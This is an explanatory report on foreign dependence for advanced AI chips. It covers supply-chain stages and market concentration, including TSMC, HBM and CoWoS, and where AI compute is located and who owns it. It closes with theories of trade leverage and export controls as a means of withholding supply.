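# Foreign dependence for advanced AI chips and the withholding of supply in a crisis

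## What is an AI chip, and what does it mean to depend on foreign ones?

In January 2026 Amazon had about one million Trainium2 chips at a single data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Amazon designed the chips and the American company Anthropic uses them for its AI models, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, makes the processors. If TSMC stopped deliveries, the chips in Indiana would keep working, but Amazon would have no other manufacturer ready to make more.

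An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the massively parallel arithmetic that AI models require for training (adjusting a model on data) and inference (running the finished model for its users). The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium series and the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. Most countries that use these chips neither design nor make them, so they depend on a few foreign companies, and on the governments that regulate those companies, for their supply. Because the chips are the main physical input to AI, governments now treat them as strategic goods, and some have withheld them as a policy tool.

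### From design to data center

Engineers design a chip by turning a list of requirements into an abstract model of the chip's logic, then translating that model into a physical layout with electronic design automation (EDA) software. As Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made*, designers can license ready-made blocks, called IP cores, from outside vendors, so a chip may contain foreign work before manufacturing begins. The layout must also fit one particular manufacturing process, and the factory that runs the process gives the designers a kit of specifications.

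Designing an AI chip takes a year or longer. Google deployed its second TPU 27 months after its first, and the next two generations at 15-month intervals, though work on different generations may have overlapped. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes design teams under heavy pressure to cut the time spent checking a design from years to months.

Nvidia, like most designers of AI chips, owns no factory. It sends its layouts to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others. The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, which works like a stencil. Other machines etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves exposed. The foundry repeats this for each layer, over hundreds of steps, until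 the wafer carries all its transistors and the metal wiring between them. The finest patterns on the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. One wafer yields dozens of AI processors, which at this stage are bare rectangles of silicon called dies.

Each advanced AI chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because slow delivery of data would waste the processor's speed. HBM consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in their own plants and ship it to TSMC. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists HBM as the chip's most expensive component.

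Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's main version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), the processor and memory chips sit side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries signals between them. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble and test the final products, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Buyers usually install AI chips in servers, often with eight GPUs each, or, for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in liquid-cooled racks of 72 GPUs.

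The data center connects thousands of these chips and supplies them with electricity. A single chip uses around 1,000 watts at full load, and everything around it uses roughly as much again. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), training clusters can need hundreds of megawatts. A country may therefore own chips and still lack the means to run them.

An AI chip takes roughly four months to go from fabrication to shipment, perhaps longer. Epoch AI's analysis of supply constraints places fabrication of the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and CoWoS packaging roughly 8 weeks before. A separate Epoch AI dataset assumes about 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, but it counts from the completion of the wafer and so excludes the weeks the wafer spends in the foundry. Design adds at least a year before fabrication, and installation adds some time after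 shipment, so a new chip needs about a year and a half to get from the first requirements to useful work. A repeat order for an existing design skips the design stage but may have to queue. Nvidia reports lead times of more than 12 months for some of its supplies, several times what the manufacturing steps seem to need.

### Compute, stock and flow

Compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI models. Counting chips is a poor way to measure it, because one chip may do several times the work of another. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the calculation:

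H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

A TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. It takes about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to match one H100, so the million at New Carlisle count as about 670,000 H100e. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

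Both measures rest on specifications, and real performance can fall well short of them or grow in ways they miss. Memory and the connections between chips matter a great deal, especially for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal H100e may therefore be able to do rather different amounts of work. The unit is still good enough for comparing whole countries over several years, and nothing better is in wide use.

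The stock of compute is the amount that exists at a given moment, and the flow is the amount that arrives in a year. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at its start, plus deliveries, minus retirements. When a supplier halts shipments, deliveries drop to zero, but the halt doesn't stop installed chips from working or change how many are retired.

Existing chips retire slowly. Epoch AI assumes they typically last three to six years, though people in the industry dispute the exact figure. New supply matters because it is large relative to the existing stock. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, over 10 million of them in that year alone. A worldwide halt in sales at the start of 2025 would have switched off no existing chips, but it would have left the world with about half the compute it had by the end of the year.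 The capacity added each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A country that loses its supply therefore keeps the chips it has but falls behind everyone who is still buying.

Chips also spend time between the foundry and the data center, in packaging plants, warehouses and half-finished buildings. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that are ready for installation, including some that are not yet running. A country's working compute may therefore rise for a while after the last delivery.

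### Four ways of depending on foreigners

The identity above describes a country that owns its chips and runs them at home. Many users of AI are in a different position, so they stand to lose different things.

A country may depend on foreign suppliers for the hardware itself. It buys chips, or servers full of them, and installs them in its own buildings. If shipments stop, it keeps the chips it has but can't add to them or replace those that fail.

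A country that owns AI chips still depends on the seller. Chips and servers fail and need spare parts and repair under warranty, and they run on the maker's software. Nvidia's GPUs use CUDA, its own programming platform, and Nvidia says more than 7.5 million developers worldwide rely on CUDA and its other tools. The company also sells licences for some of its other AI software. Governments can restrict this support through export controls. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* records that export licences have come with burdensome conditions on the installation, maintenance and use of its products, and lists an inability to provide warranty or extended service among the ways export controls could hurt the company. A country that loses maintenance and software support also loses part of its stock of working chips, though probably gradually.

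Those who rent capacity abroad send their work over a network to somebody else's chips. They hold no stock of their own, so a refusal could take away all of that capacity at once. For some countries renting is the only option. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public-cloud GPUs that divided the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Leading AI developers also do much of their work on other companies' machines, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that a developer uses from the compute that it owns. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the data center Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

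Finally, a foreign company may own or run a data center inside the country. Governments often promote domestic data centers as a way to gain control, and the location does give them a legal claim, because under the territorial principle of international law a state has jurisdiction over what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, however, a state also has jurisdiction over its own companies when they act abroad. To find out how often the two claims might conflict, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They counted a company as an operator only if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there, and left out companies that only sold the hardware or lent the money. This distinction is useful because an operator can deny access to a server, whereas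 a hardware seller has little to do with its daily running. Whether a foreign government could make the operator deny access depends, as Richardson and colleagues note, on that government's powers of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

A single building can combine several of these dependences. A ministry might keep its data in a domestic facility that an American cloud company operates, with chips from Taiwan and software from California. *Sovereign AI* (2025) argues that rules requiring data to stay in the country may help a regulator with oversight but do not reduce reliance on foreign cloud services and models.

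### Importing, depending and going without

A country depends on a foreign supplier when it has no quick substitute for what it buys. Every country also imports things that it could get elsewhere next month at a slightly higher price, and a supplier who refuses to sell those mostly hurts himself. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* defines sovereignty over AI infrastructure as the ability to design, operate and control AI systems without "excessive reliance on external actors". One way to judge whether reliance is excessive is by the time needed to find a replacement.

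By that test, the stages of production differ. Several companies, including Dell and Supermicro, can assemble servers, so losing one would cause little disruption. Changing foundries is much harder because a chip's layout is designed for one foundry's process. Moving to another means reworking the design, making new photomasks and qualifying the new supplier, which involves testing that its output meets the standard. Nvidia lists the cost and delay of qualifying a new foundry among its business risks. Only one company sells EUV machines. A stage with so few suppliers that buyers cannot replace them quickly is a chokepoint. Whoever controls a chokepoint may have leverage, the ability to change another party's behaviour by threatening or imposing a loss.

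A buyer may find a weaker substitute for a foreign chip within a month but need several years to find an equal one. It can also depend on foreign chips to train the largest models while having adequate substitutes for everyday inference.

Withholding means refusing, delaying or rationing goods or services that a buyer would otherwise get. Governments do it mainly through export controls, which are laws that require official permission, called a licence, to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. An outright ban is the extreme case, but an agency can also grant a licence for a limited period, attach conditions to it, or take a long time to issue it. Nvidia warns investors that it may lose a business opportunity while waiting for a licence.

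Companies can withhold supply for commercial reasons, without any hostility toward the buyer. When demand exceeds supply, the seller decides who has to wait or go without. Nvidia faces this problem as a customer. It lists among its risks that suppliers may go back on their commitments and that foundries may put competitors' orders ahead of its own. To secure its supply, it has paid premiums and deposits and signed long-term agreements. A small country's ministry or university cannot easily do the same.

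"Withholding" is used loosely here to include physical interruption, where the supplier wants to deliver but cannot. Nvidia's list includes heat waves, earthquakes and fires. Nobody chose the event, so nobody can reverse it in exchange for a concession. It may also take longer than an export ban to affect deliveries. A ban can stop finished chips at the border on the day it takes effect, whereas a foundry fire interrupts production near its start, so chips already past that stage should keep arriving for another two or three months.

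In practice these causes overlap. If an earthquake halves a foundry's output, the company has to choose which orders to fill, and its government may well want a say in the choice.

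## How concentrated are the design, fabrication and ownership of AI chips?

A foundry fire or an export ban hurts a buyer more when few other companies can do the same work. In fabrication, there are almost no alternatives to TSMC. It makes nearly all the leading AI chips, according to BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI. Other stages of production have two or three serious suppliers. Published market shares vary widely, often because analysts measure different things, such as revenue, factory capacity or computing power.

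### Designers and their software

According to BestHub, Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, followed by Google and Amazon. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at over 80%. Both figures can be right if the bank counts only chips that designers sell to other companies, as seems likely. Google designed its TPUs for its own data centers and was their only direct customer until 2026, so TPUs added to the world's compute without being counted in that market. Amazon has used its Trainium chips in much the same way.

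The higher figure is more realistic for a ministry that wants chips in its own building, because Google and Amazon have mostly offered their chips for rent. A ministry willing to rent has more choice of designers, though all the large ones outside China are American.

Google's share of AI compute is growing. Broadcom, the American company that helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they provide as much compute as about 2 million Nvidia H100s, which is double the previous quarter's total and roughly a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. AMD, which like Nvidia sells to outside customers, is much smaller. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

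These volumes are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Epoch AI bases them on financial reports, analysts' figures and press coverage, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident in its numbers for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. The ranking at the top is secure, but a difference of a few percentage points between two smaller designers is probably not meaningful.

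Every designer also needs EDA software. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, each take around 30% of worldwide EDA revenue by common industry estimates. Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics of Oregon and now owned by the German company Siemens, brings the top three's total to about three quarters. These shares cover software for every kind of chip. The three firms probably have a larger share for the newest processes, because a foundry has to approve the design tools for each of its processes.

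### Foundries and the 90% figure

TSMC earned nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC third with 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC a similar share, 73%. Counterpoint put Samsung's share at 7% in the first quarter, higher than TrendForce's second-quarter figure, perhaps because Counterpoint includes work that Samsung's foundry does for Samsung's own chip business.

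Revenue share covers all contract manufacturing, including display drivers and power-management chips that AI developers don't compete for. It also leaves out most of Intel's production, because Intel mainly makes its own designs. SMIC's 5.4% share is a particularly poor guide to its AI chip production. TrendForce attributes the company's growth largely to consumer electronics, memory and the smaller chips that surround an AI processor.

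The share at the leading edge matters more. Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing process with a number of nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, though it no longer describes any real dimension on the chip. The leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use processors made with TSMC's 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre families of processes.

Estimates that TSMC, or Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips differ in what they measure. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts' usual estimate of roughly 90% refers to TSMC's share of advanced capacity and may include 7-nanometre plants. For 5 nanometres and below, Epoch AI assumes a range of 85% to 95% in its model. An often repeated figure of 92%, which dates from 2019, refers to Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres. TSMC's share also includes its plants abroad, which Taiwan's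 share excludes. TSMC's share of AI accelerators is higher than all of these figures, since it makes nearly every leading model outside China.

TSMC's rivals Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Both products were small processors, Intel's for laptops and Samsung's for phones. An AI processor is much larger, so it is more likely to be spoiled by a defect, and a foundry needs a process with fewer defects to make one at a reasonable cost. Counterpoint describes Samsung as still trying to raise its yield, the proportion of chips that work.

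Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. If TSMC's rivals hold 5% to 15% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below, they have very roughly enough machines to make the AI processors of 2025 themselves, provided they make nothing else. They would still need to adapt every design and reach an acceptable yield, and the AI share of wafers is rising as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nanometres.

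### Memory, packaging, machines and materials

SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). (The shares are rounded, so they total 101%.) A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix since then. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the broker Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein inferred these figures from export statistics for the provinces where each company finishes its memory, so they are less certain than audited results.

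Shares that move this fast suggest that buyers can switch between HBM makers within about a year. But switching requires a maker with spare supply, and Epoch AI describes all three as effectively sold out. Even an experienced maker can have trouble getting customers to approve a new product. 권 cites a June 2026 TrendForce report that signal problems in SK Hynix's HBM4, the newest generation, delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. Counterpoint's HBM figures include no Chinese company, although China's CXMT raised its share of the general memory market from 4% to 10% in a year.

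Advanced packaging is closer to a monopoly. Virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS packaging, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control. The four American designers take 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS output and took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. A new customer would therefore have to displace one of them or wait for more capacity.

TSMC does not publish figures for that capacity, but industry analysts put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. They expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC, the company with the most experience, took two years to expand its capacity nearly fivefold, so a competitor starting from a small base would probably take longer to catch up.

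ASML has 100% of the market for EUV machines by any measure. The supply of materials is less concentrated. Japanese firms make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, while China is strongest in certain minerals. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy originate in China. China also has about 90% of the rare earths that chip production requires. That figure fits its share of refining better than its share of deposits, which matters for how fast other countries could respond, since a refinery usually takes less time to build than a mine.

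The table below shows the leading supplier at each stage. The replacement times in the last column are rough judgments, because nobody seems to publish comparable figures.

| Stage | Leading supplier and country | Share, and what it measures | Rough time to replace the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, United States | Over 60% of world AI compute (BestHub) | One to three years for a comparable chip; longer for the software around it |
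| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence, United States | About 30% of EDA revenue each | One or two years to move to another large vendor; many years to build a new one |
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% of sales | Perhaps a decade or more |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | 85–95% of capacity at 5 nm and below (assumed by Epoch AI) | One to three years to move a design to Samsung or Intel; about four to build a plant |
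| HBM | SK Hynix, South Korea | 50% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Up to a year to qualify another current maker; several years for a newcomer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Nearly all packaging of high-end accelerators (Epoch AI) | One to three years |
| Rare earths | Several producers, China | About 90% of what chipmaking requires (Ruberry) | Several years for new refineries, longer for mines |

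Past projects give some support for these time estimates. Google's early TPUs came 15 to 27 months apart, and Google already had a design team. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and needed nearly four years to start volume production, even with its own process and experienced engineers. The estimate for EUV is the least certain, because ASML and its partners spent decades on the technology and no other company has yet brought an EUV machine to market.

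The times also apply only if the alternative supplier is free to sell. If the US government ordered Nvidia to stop selling to a country, it would probably order AMD to stop as well, and then AMD's ability to design a comparable chip would not help that country.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' market shares:

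HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one firm's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when the index exceeds 1,800.

For foundries, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) lists TrendForce's shares for the ten largest companies. The calculation is:

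72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² + (five smaller firms) ≈ 5,256 + 35 + 29 + 15 + 10 + 8 ≈ 5,350

TSMC alone accounts for 98% of the result. For HBM, Counterpoint's figures give:

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 ≈ 3,900

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. That number is 1.9 for foundries and 2.6 for HBM. The HBM index, calculated the same way, was about 4,760 in the second quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 2.1 firms, so Samsung's recovery has made that market noticeably less concentrated.

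The index depends on how the market is defined. If TSMC has 90% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below, the index for that narrower market is at least 8,100. The revenue figures therefore overstate how much choice of foundry a designer of AI chips has.

The usual calculation also treats every firm as independent, which suits a study of pricing but not of government controls. The South Korean government, for example, could restrict both SK Hynix and Samsung, even though they compete. Grouping firms by the country of their headquarters gives South Korea 83% of HBM revenue and the United States 18%, and raises the index from 3,900 to about 7,200. The same grouping raises the foundry index only from 5,350 to about 6,200, because TSMC dominates under either method. For HBM, the firm-level index is more relevant to the risk of a factory accident, and the country-level index to the risk of an embargo.

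### Location, ownership and legal control

A company can be assigned to a country by where it operates as well as by where it is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records, for each country, which ones its companies hold and which ones take place on its soil. Switzerland has nine positions through its companies but only one through production and operations on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection proves that the government has control.

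Micron has its headquarters in Idaho but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so a war in East Asia could cut off part of the 18% share of HBM that is counted as American. Share ownership is an even weaker guide to security of supply than the location of a company's headquarters. Foreign investors hold most of TSMC's shares and Taiwan's government holds only about 6%, but Taiwanese law governs what leaves the plants in Taiwan.

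A government can also have legal power over a stage of production that foreign companies carry out abroad. The US foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Chip factories nearly everywhere use some American equipment, so the rule can cover a great deal of foreign production. For example, Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then effectively closed that market, according to Epoch AI.

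A single TPU may involve all of these divisions. Google designs it in California, TSMC makes and packages it in Taiwan with Dutch machines and perhaps South Korean memory, and Google may then install it in Finland. The hardest manufacturing steps take place in Taiwan and Google owns the finished chip, but at least the United States, Taiwan and Finland have some legal claim over it at some point.

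### How much production is outside Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona plant is the main exception to the company's concentration in Taiwan. It began operating in 2025, according to BestHub. The plant makes 4-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia uses for its Blackwell processors. TSMC does not publish the plant's output, but in 2020 it announced a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC produced a total of about 325,000 wafers a month at 3 and 5 nanometres in late 2025. At its planned capacity, the Arizona plant would make about 6% of that total.

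Samsung's advanced plants are mostly in South Korea and Intel's are mostly in the United States. If these two companies hold about 10% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, and TSMC's Arizona plants add another 5 or 6 percentage points, roughly 15% of leading-edge capacity is outside Taiwan. Both inputs are uncertain, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 20%. TSMC's plants in Japan and China don't count towards this share because they make older kinds of chips.

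The four American designers used roughly 35,000 leading-edge wafers a month in 2025. At 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC's Arizona site could in principle have made more than half of these if every chip had suited its process and TSMC had turned away Apple and its other customers there.

Packaging removes much of that advantage. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips are still packaged in Taiwan. A processor made in Arizona therefore usually has to be shipped to Taiwan before it can be used, and an interruption there would leave it unfinished. One faint sign of change is that 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia, where Intel has packaging plants, according to 권. Some of that memory may be packaged with processors there, but it could also have gone for testing or onward shipment.

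### Where the chips end up

Because AI chips depend on Taiwanese packaging, a finished chip must leave Taiwan to reach almost any user, so customs records should capture it. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, combines customs data with estimates of the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in all other countries.

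The American share is rising. According to 何, the United States accounted for 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% by compute, so the average chip in China has roughly half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

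Trade records have serious gaps. A customs form may describe a shipment as a server or a computer part without saying which processors are inside. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds and makes roughly a tenth, so it should import about 15% of world production. Official data show only $40 billion of chip imports, about 3% of the world total. Many of the missing chips presumably arrive inside finished products, so estimating AI compute from customs data requires tracking servers as well as bare chips.

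Importing and exporting countries' trade records may also differ. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers consistent with smuggling. Trade records will also miss more chips as packaging moves out of Taiwan, because a chip fabricated, packaged and installed in the United States never crosses a border in finished form.

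An older method counts known clusters of AI chips instead of shipments. MUFG's newsletter, using data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the United States at 75% of frontier AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union below 5%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its data on Chinese clusters include only verified systems and should be treated as a lower bound. Known clusters made up perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in early 2025, so Europe's small share could partly reflect which owners publicise their machines. Even so, counts of clusters and of shipments, which are quite different methods, both put about three quarters of the compute in the United States.

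### Who owns them and who runs them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure is close to the 72% for imports only by coincidence. The import data count chips by the country where they end up, while the ownership data count them by the company that owns them, wherever they are. Chips in a Microsoft data center in Sweden therefore count toward the 71% but not the 72%.

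Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns the most AI computing capacity, around 5 million H100e, or about a quarter of the world's total. Google's own TPUs make up nearly 4 million of that. Epoch AI makes these estimates by dividing its sales figures for Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei chips among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' reports and studies of large data centers. The estimates omit chips from smaller designers, and coverage before 2023 is thin. The gaps in early coverage have little effect on the current total because older chips are now a small part of the stock. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

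Developers rent much of this compute. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Like a foreign ministry that uses a cloud service, both companies depend on hardware they don't own, but they are under the same government as their suppliers.

Estimates of China's share of AI compute depend heavily on the method. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute in Epoch AI's ownership data, half the share in its import data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the category of Chinese companies covers those based in China and does not imply that the Chinese government owns the chips. The ownership estimate infers which chips went to China largely from the product, such as Huawei's Ascend chips and models like the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. It leaves out compute that Chinese companies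 rent abroad and smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute.

China has 5% of the world's AI compute by recorded ownership, 10% by physical location and 12.5% by access. These definitions explain most of the range, though measurement error and the different dates of the estimates must explain some of it. The 10% figure is probably the most useful for judging the effect of an export ban on chips, because rented foreign capacity falls under other rules.

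US companies operate many of the data centers outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues reviewed 775 data center projects and found that US companies operated 48% of the total, weighted by investment value. They used investment as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects disclose their chips, and they present the result as an initial estimate. The proxy is rough because a project's budget also covers land, buildings and power, and an expensive data center may hold few AI chips.

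If the figure is roughly right, the American position abroad is much stronger than the import data suggest. American companies may run a large fraction of the 28% of AI compute that is outside the United States. The review also considers only who operates the compute, so a French or Indian operator counts as domestic even if all its accelerators come from Nvidia, and operators outside China have few other suppliers.

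## When does a supplier's position give it leverage?

A buyer with only one source of chips is in a weak position, but the supplier may still be unable to change its behavior. Russia provided more than half of Germany's gas imports in 2021, yet Germany kept sending weapons to Ukraine after Russia stopped pipeline deliveries in 2022. Theories of economic coercion try to explain why some such threats work and many fail.

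### Trade as a source of power

The modern theory begins with Albert Hirschman, an economist who fled Nazi Germany and published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945. According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, the book received one brief summary in a political science journal and other economists rarely if ever cited it, though its ideas have recently attracted new interest.

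Hirschman described two ways in which trade strengthens a state. The supply effect is that imports give a country goods it needs in a war. The influence effect is that trading partners come to rely on the country, which gives it power over them because it can stop the trade. This power is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and when replacing it would take longer and be more painful.

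Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. A break in trade would therefore have harmed Bulgaria severely and Germany only slightly. Germany encouraged this dependence by paying high prices for crops that Bulgaria would have struggled to sell elsewhere. To measure how far each country's trade depended on a few partners, Hirschman devised a forerunner of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

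Theodore Moran, a political economist at Georgetown University, studied the problem from the buyer's side in 1990, when American officials worried about foreign parts in American weapons. GAO's *Industrial Base* (1994), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, summarises his test as the 4/4/50 rule, under which a market is vulnerable if four or fewer foreign companies, or four or fewer foreign countries, supply more than half of it. The reasoning comes from the economics of cartels. A handful of suppliers can agree to put pressure on a buyer, but among many suppliers, one will usually break such an agreement to make the sale. By this rule, the markets for foundry work, high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and EUV machines are all vulnerable for almost any country that imports AI chips.

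A test based on market concentration alone would rule out few markets. Two experts told GAO that the Pentagon's requirements are often so specific that almost every market has very few potential suppliers. The test also ignores how badly the buyer needs the item and whether the supplier's country is friendly or hostile.

*Foreign Acquisitions and National Security* (Moran 2009) sets out a later, stricter version of this test for reviews of company takeovers. A supplier can credibly withhold a product at great cost to the buyer only if the industry is tightly concentrated, close substitutes are few and switching is expensive. It isn't enough for the product to be crucial. Steel goes into more than 4,000 kinds of American military equipment, but the four largest exporting countries had no more than 40% of the world's steel trade, and many others could have filled an order. Moran therefore saw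 little danger in a Russian company's purchase of an Oregon steelmaker.

In 1989 Nikon offered to buy the American company Perkin-Elmer's business in steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. Nikon already had about half of the world market and Canon another fifth, so the sale would have left American chipmakers with few other suppliers. Silicon Valley Group, an American company, took over the business instead. A decade later it was struggling, and the Dutch company ASML offered to buy it. American officials could accept dependence on a foreign near-monopolist or rely on a weaker domestic company that might fail. Intel's chief executive urged them to approve the sale, and they did.

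Moran found few suppliers that had used such a position against the United States. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, American companies made 91 requests for government help in speeding up deliveries for the military. Only five concerned foreign suppliers, and auditors found no evidence that those suppliers or their governments had held back deliveries. Moran gives one clear counterexample, in which Japan's trade ministry, under pressure from Socialist members of parliament, forced the American subsidiary of the Japanese company Kyocera to withhold advanced ceramic technology from the Tomahawk cruise missile program. But all these suppliers were in friendly countries, so the record is weak evidence of what a rival would do.

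American policy now seems to follow a similar logic. Adao and Kooi collected data on US reviews of foreign takeovers and find that regulation is tighter in sectors with higher defense demand and in sectors that rely more on inputs that contracts cannot secure.

### Hubs and the governments that control them

Hirschman and Moran wrote mainly about buyers and their direct suppliers, but a government can also block a sale between two foreign companies. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of the sanctions it reimposed applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America.

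Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. They argue that networks of finance, information and production tend to develop hubs, a few participants through which most of the traffic passes. Large providers have lower costs and learn more from experience, and newcomers prefer to join the network everyone else uses. Companies build hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

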